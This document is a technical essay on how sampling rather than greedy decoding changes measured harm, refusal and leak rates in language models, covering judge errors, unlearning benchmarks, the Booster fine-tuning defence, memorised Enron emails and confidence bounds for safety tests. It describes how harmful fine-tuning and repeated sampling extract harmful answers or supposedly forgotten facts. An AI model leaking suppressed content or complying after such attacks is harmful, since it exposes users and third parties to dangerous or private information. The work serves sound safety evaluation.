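A model's starting rate limits how much sampling can change its average. The hardened version of Llama 3 8B had a greedy score of 1%, so sampling could hardly lower it, and its single-answer rate was the same at all three temperatures. Fraser's fine-tuned models and Scholten's older ones had much more harmful behaviour that sampling could bring out. Prasad and Pal likewise found the most flips in vulnerable models. But a model's strength doesn't predict the direction of the change. Llama 2's rate stayed at around 20%, Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 16% to 12%, and the rates for Fraser's Llama-based models rose from a much higher starting point.

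The choice of prompts matters too, because models' answers vary most on requests that may not deserve a refusal. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers have the same label. By that measure, 89% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another well-known study and found that some asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged only one of the ten prompts about political activities to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A model that answers such questions on some runs and refuses on others has an inconsistent policy, but it isn't necessarily dangerous. A prompt set with many such questions will produce many flips, and its average rate of harmful answers will be a poor measure of serious harm.

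High temperatures can also make the text incoherent, which distorts measured harm rates. In a pilot for *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, an automatic detector flagged 70.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers as degenerate at a temperature of 1.5, and 99.97% at a temperature of 2, even with a top-p of 0.9. The researchers had to switch this model to a different sampling method. If a judge counts gibberish as safe, incoherence lowers the measured harm rate. For example, if 30% of answers are gibberish and 10% of the rest are harmful, the measured rate is 7%. Judges can also make the opposite mistake. Huang and colleagues' judge marked some answers containing only an end-of-text marker as harmful, until the researchers filtered those answers out. Results from temperatures of 1.5 or 2 are therefore weak evidence about products, which mostly run at 1 or below.

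Results can depend more on the choice of judge than on the choice of decoder. Larsen had two models judge the same 35,040 answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. One found full compliance in 5.6% of them, and the other in 8.3%. When Larsen kept only the answers on which the judges agreed, the share of prompts that flipped fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, so up to a third of the apparent flips may have come from the judging. Counting partial compliance as refusal also reduced the average share of prompts that flipped across all four models, from 24.9% to 11.4%.

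In Kaya's test, the automatic judge labeled 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful, while Kaya labeled 38.3% harmful. Many replies reached the 128-token limit just as the model was starting to comply. Kaya counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver harmful content, while the judge tended to count a reply only if it contained the content itself. The gap of 17 percentage points between the judge and Kaya is far larger than the four-point difference between greedy and sampled answers in the table for Llama 3.1 8B.

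A judge that is equally wrong about greedy and sampled answers would do less damage to a comparison. But Chouldechova and colleagues show that a comparison can go wrong when a judge makes different errors on the two sides. If a share a of the answers is truly harmful, then on average the judge will report:

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Here t is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose the true rate is 5% for both greedy and sampled answers, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful ones. If it wrongly flags 2% of safe greedy answers but 5% of safe sampled ones, which are more varied and sometimes odd, the measured rate will be 6.4% for greedy decoding and 9.3% for sampling, a large increase even though the true rate is the same. Few papers report a judge's accuracy separately for greedy and sampled answers.

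### Averages and single prompts

For open models at temperatures up to about 1, a greedy score is usually a fair guide to the average harm rate under sampling. In most comparisons, the average stays about the same or moves by a few percentage points, and it falls about as often as it rises. A developer whose model scores 15% in a greedy run has little reason to expect a sampled average of 40% on the same prompts. A gap of two points between two models is harder to interpret, because it could easily be smaller than the effect of the decoder, the judge or the random seed used in training.

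Greedy runs appear to be a much worse guide to individual prompts than to the average rate. In Larsen's experiment, between a tenth and a quarter of prompts received more than one label at a temperature of 1, and in Prasad and Pal's most unstable cases, as many as half of the decisions flipped. To know whether a model has stopped answering a particular dangerous question, a developer has to sample that question repeatedly, including when a safety update has supposedly fixed it.

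Researchers have published very little on how sampling affects harmful-answer rates in frontier models. The largest model with known results has 27 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 13 billion. Fraser and colleagues ran some tests on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller commercial model, but couldn't control its fine-tuning well enough to compare it directly with the open models. Outsiders can't get greedy answers from the newest Claude and Gemini models, and OpenAI's replay study didn't compare decoding settings.

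Results from small models may not apply to frontier models. Many frontier models sample a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which could make their decisions more or less consistent. Their greedy harm rates on standard prompts are also likely to be low, so sampling could raise the average much more than it could lower it. If a model gave safe greedy answers to all 12,000 of AILuminate's official prompts, but its sampled answers to 120 of them were harmful 10% of the time, one sampled answer per prompt would produce about 12 violations, the most that the benchmark's top grade allows.

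## Harms that greedy runs missed and sampling revealed

If a company has promised to remove a particular fact from its model, a single sampled answer containing that fact is a failure, even if the model's average is stable and its greedy answer omits the fact. Researchers have looked for such failures in models that underwent unlearning, models with a defence against malicious fine-tuning, and models that memorised parts of their training data.

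### A model made to forget Harry Potter

Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that earlier researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They asked it questions about the books and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the right keyword. Greedy decoding gave no sign that the model had retained the answers. They then sampled 1,024 answers to each question with a top-p of 0.9 and calculated a 99% upper confidence limit on each question's leak rate. For 38% of the questions, this limit was above 10%.

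The observed leak rates were a little lower than that. With 1,024 answers, the limit passes 10% once about 80 of them leak, a rate of 8%. At that rate, someone who asked the question 20 times would still have about an 81% chance of getting the right keyword at least once.

A model can also produce a keyword by chance. To measure how often this happens, the researchers would have needed a similar model that had never read anything about Harry Potter, which would be hard to build. TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors, avoids this problem because researchers teach a model facts about the authors before trying to make it forget some of them. They can therefore also train a comparison model that is never taught the facts to be forgotten.

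Scholten and colleagues used TOFU with a small model, Phi-1.5, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely its wording matched the correct one. They tried gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the unwanted answers, and gradient difference, which also keeps training the model on what it should remember. As mentioned earlier, the average sampled scores for these two methods matched their greedy scores of 0.32 and 0.33, so a greedy run would have correctly predicted what a typical user sees after asking once.

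Scholten and colleagues treat the wide spread of the sampled answers as a risk in itself and propose a score equal to the mean plus two standard deviations. That makes sense if one leak is enough to cause harm, but a score based on wording is a poor way to detect leaks. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, an invented author writes historical fiction. A model that wrongly said she wrote fantasy still scored 0.8 for wording, because the rest of the sentence was nearly the same.

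### Two hundred answers per question

Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore used a separate model to check whether each answer implied the correct fact. Their study, first released in November 2025 and later revised, sampled 200 answers to each question in three unlearning benchmarks. For TOFU, they tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 400 questions about the 20 authors it was meant to forget.

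The table shows the share of these questions on which the model revealed the fact. The sampled results use a temperature and top-p of 1.0.

| Model | Greedy answer | One sampled answer | At least one of 128 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 34.3% | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| GradDiff (gradient difference) | 29.5% | 26.1% | 83.5% |
| NPO with an entropy penalty | 25.2% | 24.6% | 76.4% |
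| NPO | 19.0% | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5% | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | – | 4.9% | 60.2% |
| RULE | – | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| Never trained on the 20 authors | 8.3% | 16.9% | 62.2% |

NPO penalises a model for assigning the unwanted answers a higher probability than it did before unlearning. BLUR-NPO is a variant that prioritises between forgetting and keeping the model useful. LoUK is another published method, and Reisizadeh and colleagues developed RULE themselves.

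The paper argues that greedy tests create an illusion of forgetting. This is quite a good description of BLUR-NPO, whose greedy score is close to that of the model that never saw the data. Greedy testing didn't create that illusion for GradDiff, because greedy leaks fell only from 34.3% to 29.5%, which already showed that the method had mostly failed.

For the unlearned models with both figures, the greedy score and the rate for one sampled answer differ by less than four percentage points. Reisizadeh and colleagues show how a small difference can arise because the leaks that sampling adds and removes largely cancel out, using a model whose averages match NPO's. Its greedy answer was safe on 81% of the questions, but 10.7% of the sampled answers to those questions leaked. On the other 19%, where the greedy answer leaked, only 62.4% of the sampled answers leaked. Per 100 questions, sampling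 therefore added about 8.7 leaks and removed about 7.1.

The values in the last column are much higher, but about a quarter of the questions under NPO still didn't leak in 128 answers. If every question had the same 20.6% chance of a leak per answer, practically all of them would have leaked, so the leaks must be concentrated on the other three quarters.

Scholten and colleagues proposed one of these methods to fix the problem. It adds an entropy penalty to NPO, which makes the model less random on the questions it should forget. In their own tests, the penalty greatly reduced the spread of the scores. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' test, NPO leaked slightly more with the penalty than without it, whether they sampled one answer or 128. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the two teams used different models, scoring and training settings, and Scholten and colleagues also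 lowered the temperature automatically whenever the model was confident. But reducing randomness can only help if the answer that becomes more likely is safe.

### The model that never saw the data

The last row of the table is the most important for interpreting the others. This model never learned anything about the 20 authors, yet it answered 62.2% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts. It must have been guessing. Questions about an author's genre or gender have only a few plausible answers, so 128 guesses will often include the right one.

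The study's examples from news articles show the same thing. Asked which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, a model that had never seen the article correctly answered 669 in at least one of 64 attempts. Another such model correctly said that hackers had stolen 100 gigabytes of data, a natural round number to guess.

At 128 answers per question, BLUR-NPO and LoUK leaked on fewer questions than this control model did, so their scores of 55.2% and 60.2% don't show whether the models retain facts about the authors. A model could retain some facts and still score below the control by guessing less often at the others.

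At 128 answers, NPO scores 74.5%, which is 12 points above the control, and GradDiff scores 83.5%, which is 21 points above it. These gaps are much smaller than the raw scores, but they are still good evidence that something survived unlearning, because guessing alone should not put a model that far ahead.

With one answer per question, greedy decoding separates the unlearned models from the control more clearly than sampling does. NPO leaks 10.7 points more than the control under greedy decoding but only 3.7 points more under sampling. A model that knows nothing about an author spreads its probability over many guesses. Its top guess is usually wrong, but sampling sometimes picks a right one, which raises the control's score from 8.3% to 16.9%. A tester checking whether a model remembers something could learn more from a greedy run than from one sampled answer per question.

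A score far below the control is also a bit suspicious. RULE repeatedly samples the model's own answers, picks out the ones that leak, and trains the model against them. This cut leaks to 4.1% at 128 answers without making the model less useful on other authors, but a model that knew nothing would give the right answer far more often. If a question has two plausible answers and the model never gives one of them in 128 attempts, a person who notices this can work out which answer the developer wanted to hide. This might matter for keeping a private fact secret, though it hardly matters for preventing the model from printing a dangerous instruction.

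Among the eight models with both greedy and single-answer sampled averages, the ranking was the same under both methods except that BLUR-NPO and the control swapped places. The order can still change with more attempts. LoUK leaked less than half as often as BLUR-NPO with one answer and slightly less often with 64, but it leaked more often with 128.

### Top-p, temperature and the first token

Reisizadeh and colleagues found that top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. On TOFU, leaks hardly rose with repeated attempts when top-p was 0.2 and temperature was 1.0, but they rose clearly when top-p was 1.0 and temperature was 0.2.

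A top-p of 0.2 usually leaves only the most likely token, so at most steps it gives the same result as greedy decoding. But a low temperature keeps every token possible. If a safe token has a probability of 0.7 and a leaking one 0.3, a temperature of 0.2 cuts the leaking token's probability to about 1.4%. Over 128 attempts, it would still appear at least once 84% of the time.

The finding shows that developers can't rely on a low temperature to keep a model from revealing forgotten facts. It also means that a test described as "sampled" may reveal almost nothing beyond a greedy run if its top-p is very low. The finding offers little evidence for choosing between the top-p values that products are likely to use, such as 0.9 and 1.0.

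Reisizadeh and colleagues use a question about the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland to illustrate how one sampled token can bring out the rest of a forgotten answer. The correct price was £45.50. In the leaking answers, the model gave "4" a probability of 18% after the pound sign, but gave the final "0" a probability of 86%. The example is weaker than it looks, because it rests on two leaking answers and almost any language model would give a zero a high probability after "£45.5". A fair test would compare these probabilities with those of the model that was not trained on the article.

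### News articles and hazardous biology

On the other two benchmarks, the results depended heavily on the type of question. MUSE-News asks about BBC articles and scores each answer by the share of the correct answer's words it contains. NPO's score rose from 0.23 with one answer to 0.94 for the best of 128, close to the 0.97 that the model scored before unlearning. BLUR-NPO's score rose from 0.12 to 0.79, and RULE's from 0.15 to 0.68, even though RULE had nearly eliminated leaks on TOFU. Most of the correct answers are short phrases or numbers, so guessing probably accounts for some of the increase here too.

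WMDP uses four-option multiple-choice questions to test whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge, in this case about biology. A model guessing at random would answer a question correctly at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time, so a rising score over repeated attempts isn't evidence that the model still has the knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues also had the models answer in their own words and used another model to judge the results. Models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts the internal representation of the unwanted material, leaked almost nothing when temperature and top-p were both 0.2, but leaks clearly increased over repeated attempts when both were 1.0.

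NPO scored 26% on WMDP under greedy decoding, and its score stayed the same however many answers the researchers sampled. The scores matched because the model had stopped giving meaningful answers, so the match doesn't show that the greedy test was reliable. When the researchers added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", NPO chose it more than 90% of the time, and its free-form answers were gibberish.

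### A defence that held only for the top answer

Companies such as OpenAI let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples. A few harmful examples in the uploaded data can undo much of the model's safety training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, proposed a way to make a model more resistant before any customer gets access to it. (They are not the Huang and colleagues behind the decoding experiment described earlier.)

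Booster works during safety training. At each step, it rehearses an attack by briefly adjusting the model to fit some harmful answers, and it measures how much the fit improves. It then trains the model to keep that improvement small while still learning to refuse. In symbols, it minimises

f(w) + λ × (h(w) − h(w′))

Here w is the model's current weights, f is its error on safe refusals, and h is its error on harmful answers. The weights after one rehearsed attack step are w′, and λ sets how much the resistance counts.

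To test Booster, the researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, and then gave them 1,000 new harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B answered 33.7% of the instructions harmfully without Booster and 8.3% with it. For Qwen2-7B, the rate fell from 25.5% to 1.6%. The protection weakened when more of the examples were harmful. With a fifth of them harmful, Llama-2-7B's rate was 25.5% with Booster and 61.7% without it.

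*The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, finds that models protected by Booster appear safe under greedy decoding but not under sampling. It calls this "compliant leakage". The attack moves probability from refusal tokens to compliant ones, but a refusal token remains the most likely. The abstract doesn't give the size of the effect, so it isn't clear how much of Booster's reported gains would disappear under sampling.

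The explanation is plausible because Booster simulates only one step of an attack, while a real attack takes many. In Huang and Hu's main test, the fine-tuning goes through 1,000 examples 20 times in batches of ten, which makes 2,000 steps. If these steps gradually lowered the probability of a refusal opening from 0.99 to 0.55, each would have to reduce the odds by only about 0.2%. With the same branch rates as in the earlier two-branch example, the harm rate would rise from 2% to 43%, and a greedy run would still produce a refusal.

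The workshop paper proposes a second defence that monitors this shift throughout the customer's fine-tuning, and reports that it consistently reduces harm under sampling. However, the new defence would add computation each time a customer fine-tunes a model, whereas Booster adds it only once, when the company trains the original model.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) directly measures the probability that an answer opens with a refusal, in five models fine-tuned on harmful data. In the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the attack lowered this probability from 0.86 to 0.05, and a defence called SafeHold raised it back to 0.59. With SafeHold, the probability ranged from 0.34 to 0.77 across the five models. If every prompt had a refusal probability of 0.59, the model would usually refuse under greedy decoding, but about four in ten sampled answers would open some other way. Greedy and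 sampled refusal rates would match if the model instead always refused 59% of the prompts and never refused the rest. The measure counts only 22 known refusal openings, so it may miss refusals worded differently.

### Memorised emails

Language models can repeat passages from their training data, including private details. When releasing models such as Gemini and Llama, developers have reported how often this happens, typically measuring it with greedy decoding. The usual test gives the model the start of a training passage and checks whether it continues with exactly the same words.

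*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) compared this test with sampling on 10,000 examples from the Enron emails, a public collection that was part of the training data for the open Pythia models. Each prompt was 50 tokens long, and the model had to reproduce the next 50 exactly. Sampling used a temperature of 1 and kept only the 40 most likely tokens at each step.

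Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of the passages under greedy decoding. With unlimited sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, it could reproduce 9.04%, nearly seven times as many. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The remaining passages can't be produced this way because each contains at least one token outside the top 40.

In one case, the greedy answer matched the email for 36 tokens, then diverged because the correct next token was the model's second choice. After that token, the model's first choice was correct every time. A greedy run would therefore always miss the full passage, but sampling would reproduce it 16.2% of the time. A user would need about six attempts on average to get it, and 14 for a 90% chance.

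Greedy decoding can also exaggerate what an ordinary user will see. If the correct token has a 95% probability at each of 50 steps, greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time, but sampling does so only about 8% of the time (0.95^50). When passages count only if they have at least a 50% chance of appearing, sampling from Pythia 2.8B takes more than 17 attempts to match the greedy rate. When the required chance is 99.9%, it takes more than 169. The greedy rate is therefore too high for a user who asks once or twice, although it is too low for someone who can keep trying.

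Hayes and colleagues also found a case in which greedy decoding ranked two models incorrectly. Pythia 1B reproduced more passages than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar open model, under greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo reproduced more under sampling, whatever the number of attempts. A company choosing between them to protect private data would have picked the worse model if it had relied on the greedy result.

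This study has a much more convincing control than TOFU does. Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on 10,000 emails that the model had never seen. With 500,000 attempts each, 0.3% of these emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages. Repeated sampling is better evidence of memory when the target is long and exact, because a model can easily guess an author's genre but is very unlikely to guess 50 tokens in a row. However, this test ignores near-copies, which could reveal a private fact just as well.

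### Second choices

In all three kinds of case, text that never appears in a greedy run is still likely enough to appear when the model samples. NPO and similar methods make an unwanted answer less likely, and the greedy score improves as soon as a different answer is more likely. With Booster, a harmful answer becomes more likely during the attack but remains slightly less likely than the top answer. Nobody had tried to suppress anything in the Pythia models, where the right token was the second most likely.

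A greedy run can miss something even without suppression training. On TOFU, the score of the model that had not yet undergone unlearning also rose, from 28.8% with one answer to 88.6% with 128, a larger increase than NPO's. It is unsurprising that the original model eventually produces a fact it was taught. But unlearning comes with a claim that the information is gone, so a company that has promised to delete a fact can't treat it as harmless when that fact is still the model's second most likely answer.

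Unlearning may also leave many unwanted answers just below the top answer in probability, as in the earlier example of a defence tuned to greedy scores. None of these studies tests this directly. Researchers could measure the probability of each unwanted answer before and after training and count how many end up only slightly less likely than the replacement.

### How far this applies to ordinary chat models

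Most chat models have learned to refuse whole categories of requests instead of forgetting particular facts, and refusal appears more stable than forgetting. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a study of a safety-training method, sampled twelve answers to each of about 100 direct harmful requests, using a range of temperatures and other sampling settings. For every version of the models, at most 9% of the requests produced any harmful answers. By comparison, NPO leaked on 48% of the TOFU questions within eight answers, although much of this could be guessing, since the control scored 38%.

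In the same study, some versions of Qwen3 gave a different kind of answer from the greedy one in 20–30% of samples. All of these changes were between refusing outright and steering the user toward something safe.

Refusals may be more stable because the most likely alternatives to a refusal are often refusals too. A model that doesn't say "I'm sorry" can still say "I can't help with that". In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, 43% of answers sampled at a temperature of 2 departed from the wording of the greedy refusal within four tokens. About half of those switched to a different refusal, and many of the others may have been incoherent, as is common at that temperature. By contrast, when a model has been steered away from the right price for a driving test, one of the other prices it might name is the real one.

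The results for ordinary chat models come mainly from plain requests that the models clearly recognise as harmful. For disguised or borderline requests, refusals and compliant answers could be much closer in probability. Fine-tuning by a customer can also bring them closer, even in a model that refused reliably when its developer tested it. A greedy score from before the fine-tuning is weak evidence of how the customised model behaves, and a new greedy run could miss the damage.

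## How many samples are needed, and what a clean result proves

A model that answers a dangerous question harmfully one time in four would still refuse ten times in a row about 6% of the time, so ten straight refusals don't prove that a model has stopped answering the question. What a clean result proves depends on how many answers the tester sampled, which prompts they used, and how reliable the judge was.

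### The highest rate a clean run leaves open

To put an upper limit on a prompt's harm rate, Scholten and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard calculation from 1934. The tester samples n answers and counts the harmful ones, s. The bound is the harm rate at which s or fewer harmful answers would have only a small probability, α, of occurring. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. The general formula is

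upper bound = B(1 − α; s + 1, n − s)

Here B(q; a, b) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has a share q of its probability. Most statistical software can compute it. If none of the answers is harmful, the formula is much simpler. With a harm rate of p, the chance of n safe answers is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to α and solving for p gives

upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n)

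The table applies this formula at 95% confidence. The last column assumes the harm rate is as high as the bound allows.

| Sampled answers, none harmful | Upper bound on the harm rate | Chance of at least one harmful answer in 20 more |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 14% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 5.7% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 2.0% |

For more than about 30 answers, the bound is close to 3/n, so halving it takes twice as many answers. Even after 1,024 clean answers, a model could still produce about 2,900 harmful answers per million requests. Estimating much rarer harms requires other methods, such as importance sampling.

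A few harmful answers raise the bound without making the test useless. With two harmful answers in 100, it is 6.2%.

The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is. If a tester used it on many prompts, the bound would be too low for at most about one in 20 of them, which could mean ten wrong bounds in a test of 200 prompts. To be 95% confident that all 200 bounds hold, the tester could divide α by 200, but 100 clean answers per prompt would then bring each bound down only to 8%.

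Scholten and colleagues also give a bound for judges that award partial marks. It limits how often answers score above any chosen threshold, but because it holds for every threshold at once, it is much looser than the bound for yes-or-no verdicts. If none of 1,024 answers scores above the threshold, the bound is 3.8% instead of 0.29%. A tester who can say in advance what counts as harmful is better off with a yes-or-no verdict.

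These bounds assume independent draws with the same settings. A hundred answers to one prompt don't meet that assumption if they are decoded greedily or all use the same random seed.

Choosing only the clean runs also invalidates the calculation. A model with a harm rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of giving 100 answers with none harmful. If a developer makes 20 small changes that don't affect the rate and runs the test after each, there is a 62% chance that at least one version will pass by chance. The version chosen for release therefore needs a fresh test.

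### What the clean answers were answers to

In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), the biochemist Batalis suggests asking of any safety test what it measured and what claims that supports. These questions are useful here because the same 100 clean answers can support quite different claims.

If all 100 harmless answers are to one prompt, they put an upper bound of 3% on that prompt's harm rate, but the bound doesn't apply to other prompts. If they are single answers to 100 prompts chosen at random from a larger collection, the bound applies to the average harm rate over the collection. But 2% of the prompts in that collection could still get a harmful answer every time.

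If ten sampled answers to each of the 100 prompts are all clean, the upper limit on the average harm rate is 0.3% for those prompts, but still 3% for the whole collection. If 2% of the prompts in the collection always drew harmful answers, a random choice of 100 would miss all of them 13% of the time, and sampling ten answers to each chosen prompt wouldn't lower that chance.

If a model gives safe greedy answers to 400 randomly chosen prompts, a tester can be 95% confident that it gives harmful greedy answers to at most 0.75% of such prompts. This result does not put a comparable limit on how often the model's sampled answers are harmful.

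A system can meet a large benchmark's limit on violations without showing that its true violation rate is below that limit. AILuminate's top grade allows 12 violating answers in 12,000, or 0.1%. If its prompts were a random sample and its judge made no errors, a system with 12 violations could have a true rate of up to 0.16%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would require six or fewer violations.

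### What three samples can settle

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen recommends generating one answer per prompt under greedy decoding, three at a low temperature, more at higher temperatures, and ten when a test mixes temperatures. The paper's conclusion gives a simpler recommendation of at least three answers per prompt.

If a model gives harmful answers 5% of the time, three sampled answers will all be clean about 86% of the time, since 0.95³ is 0.857. Three clean answers can't show that a model usually refuses, because a model that gave harmful answers half the time would still produce three clean answers one time in eight. It takes five clean answers to rule out a 50% harm rate with 95% confidence, and 59 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer when the harm rate is 5%.

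However, Larsen chose these numbers for a different purpose, to find the label that a prompt gets most often. At a temperature of 1, one answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of five answers 90.3% of the time, and the majority label of three answers matched it 94.8% of the time. One greedy answer matched the majority label 98.7% of the time, but it was compared only with other greedy answers.

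Three answers work fairly well for finding the majority verdict when the prompt is not borderline. If the harm rate is 5%, at least two of the three answers will be safe 99.3% of the time. If it is 40%, at least two will be harmful about 35% of the time, which gives the wrong verdict. But a developer worried about misuse needs to know more than the majority verdict, because that verdict is "safe" for both a prompt with a 5% harm rate and one with a rate of zero.

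Larsen also estimated how many attempts an attacker would need. In 454 cases across the four models, at least one of a model's 20 answers to a prompt complied fully. For these cases, the median expected number of attempts to get such an answer was two. That is worrying for those prompts, but the selection leaves out most prompts with low harm rates, since a prompt with a rate of 1% has only an 18% chance of producing a harmful answer in 20 attempts.

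### More prompts or more answers per prompt

A tester who can afford 2,000 answers could ask 2,000 prompts once each or 200 prompts ten times each. A formula from Evan Miller of Anthropic helps with this choice. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set and splits the uncertainty in the average score into two parts. One comes from which questions happened to be in the test, and the other from the randomness of the answers. For harm rates, with m prompts and k answers per prompt, the formula becomes

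variance of the average = [Var(p) + E(p(1 − p))/k] / m

Var(p) is the variance of the harm rate across prompts, and E(p(1 − p)) is the variance of a single answer, averaged over prompts. Sampling more answers per prompt shrinks only the second term, while adding prompts shrinks both.

Suppose one prompt in ten has a harm rate of 50% and the rest have a rate of zero. The average rate is 5% and the standard deviation between prompts is 15 percentage points, so Var(p) is 0.0225 and E(p(1 − p)) is 0.025. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance of the average, is as follows.

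| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Total answers | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1.54 |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 1.32 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.12 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 1.09 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.49 |

Doubling the number of prompts to 400 and asking each once reduces the standard error slightly more than asking the original 200 ten times each, with a fifth as many answers. Even an unlimited number of answers to the original 200 prompts would leave a standard error of 1.06 points.

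This assumes that new prompts are cheap. If a prompt costs R times as much to prepare as an answer costs to generate and judge, the most efficient number of answers per prompt is about

k = √(R × E(p(1 − p)) / Var(p))

In the example, this gives one answer per prompt if a prompt takes the same resources as an answer, and about ten if it takes 100 times as many. Producing a prompt with an automated attack can take a lot of computation. For GCG, the attack described earlier, R is about 512 if the tester counts passes through the model. With the same spread of harm rates, the tester would make the best use of the computation by sampling about 24 answers to each attack prompt.

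Sometimes the prompts in the test are the only ones that matter, for example when they ask about 200 specific facts that a company has promised to delete. The first term in the formula then disappears because there is no larger set to generalise to. In the example above, sampling ten answers per prompt instead of one would then cut the standard error from 1.12 points to 0.35.

A common mistake is to treat all the answers as independent. For 200 prompts with ten answers each, that would give a standard error of 0.49 points, less than half the correct figure. Miller advises averaging the scores for each prompt first, then computing the standard error from those averages.

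Related prompts also provide less information than independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times larger. Safety benchmarks often contain groups too, such as one harmful request rewritten in ten styles. If the model treats all ten alike, they provide little more information than one.

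When two models answer the same prompts, Miller recommends analyzing the difference between their scores on each prompt. Some prompts are hard for both models, and much of that variation cancels out in the difference. If the two sets of scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them this way halves the variance of the difference. Pairing is also the right way to compare greedy and sampled answers from one model.

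Small differences between models are often noise. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, re-analyses a public comparison of several models. A third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

### Why not just lower the temperature?

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to avoid noise, unless the aim is to study the model at the new temperature. Someone testing a product that runs at temperature 0 should therefore use 0.

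Miller argues that lowering the temperature may only shift variance from sampling to differences between prompts. Suppose the harm rates at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the greedy answer to each prompt is harmful whenever most sampled answers are. With one sampled answer per prompt, the variance of a score is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between prompts and 1/6 from sampling. Greedy decoding removes the sampling variance, but it turns every harm rate into either 0 or 1, which raises the variance between prompts to 1/4. The total is the same, and the tester can no longer reduce it by sampling more answers per prompt.

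Greedy decoding can also change the average. In a version of Miller's second example, the harm rates are spread evenly between 0 and 2/3. The sampled average is 33%, but only a quarter of the prompts have a rate above one half, so the greedy score is 25%. Greedy decoding also makes the variance between prompts about five times as high.

If every prompt had the 29% harm rate of the two-branch example, the usual standard error of the greedy score would be zero, so a badly wrong score would look extremely precise.

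Miller suggests that when a single token decides the result, using that token's probability as the score is a better way to remove sampling noise. For the two-branch prompt, the compliant opening has a probability of 30%, which is very close to the harm rate. The method doesn't work for models that reason before answering, and many companies don't reveal token probabilities.

### Estimating the chance of harm over several attempts

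The average harm rate is not enough to calculate the at-least-once rate for a set of prompts. In the earlier example where one prompt in ten has a harm rate of 50%, five attempts at each prompt produce at least one harmful answer on 9.7% of prompts. Putting the 5% average into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^5 would give 23%.

The tester instead has to estimate the rate for each prompt and then average the results. If c of the n answers to a prompt are harmful, an unbiased estimate for k attempts is

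1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no harmful answer. If two of 20 answers are harmful, 8,568 of the 15,504 ways to choose five answers leave out both harmful ones. The estimated at-least-once rate for five attempts is therefore 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 44.7%.

A tester might instead calculate 1 − 0.9^5 from the observed harm rate of 10%, which gives 41.0%. This method underestimates the at-least-once rate on average, because that rate rises more and more slowly as the harm rate increases. Overestimating the harm rate therefore raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

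The unbiased formula needs at least k answers per prompt, so a benchmark with one answer per prompt can't use it to estimate the risk over repeated attempts. It also gives zero whenever none of the sampled answers is harmful, even if the sample is small. A clean result therefore needs an upper bound, which for k attempts is 1 − α^(k/n), where n is the number of answers sampled and 1 − α is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, 20 clean answers only show that the chance of harm over five attempts is at most 53%. To show that 20 attempts at one prompt carry at most a 5% risk, a tester would need 1,169 clean answers.

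### When the judge makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the judge is always right, as do the definitions of Scholten and colleagues, which assume "a perfect oracle". A real judge's false alarms add up over repeated answers. If it wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers and its errors were independent, a perfectly safe model would appear to have an at-least-once rate of 63% over 100 answers.

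*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic monitoring system in which Claude assesses each conversation just after responding. At the same false-positive rate of 1%, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful. It looks for harmful requests as well as harmful answers, so it isn't a benchmark judge. But its results show that a 1% rate can be useful in monitoring, even though it is far too high for a test that counts the worst of 100 answers.

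A clean result also proves less when the judge misses harmful answers. If the judge catches only 78% of them, 100 answers with no flags put an upper bound of 3.8% on the harm rate, instead of 3.0%.

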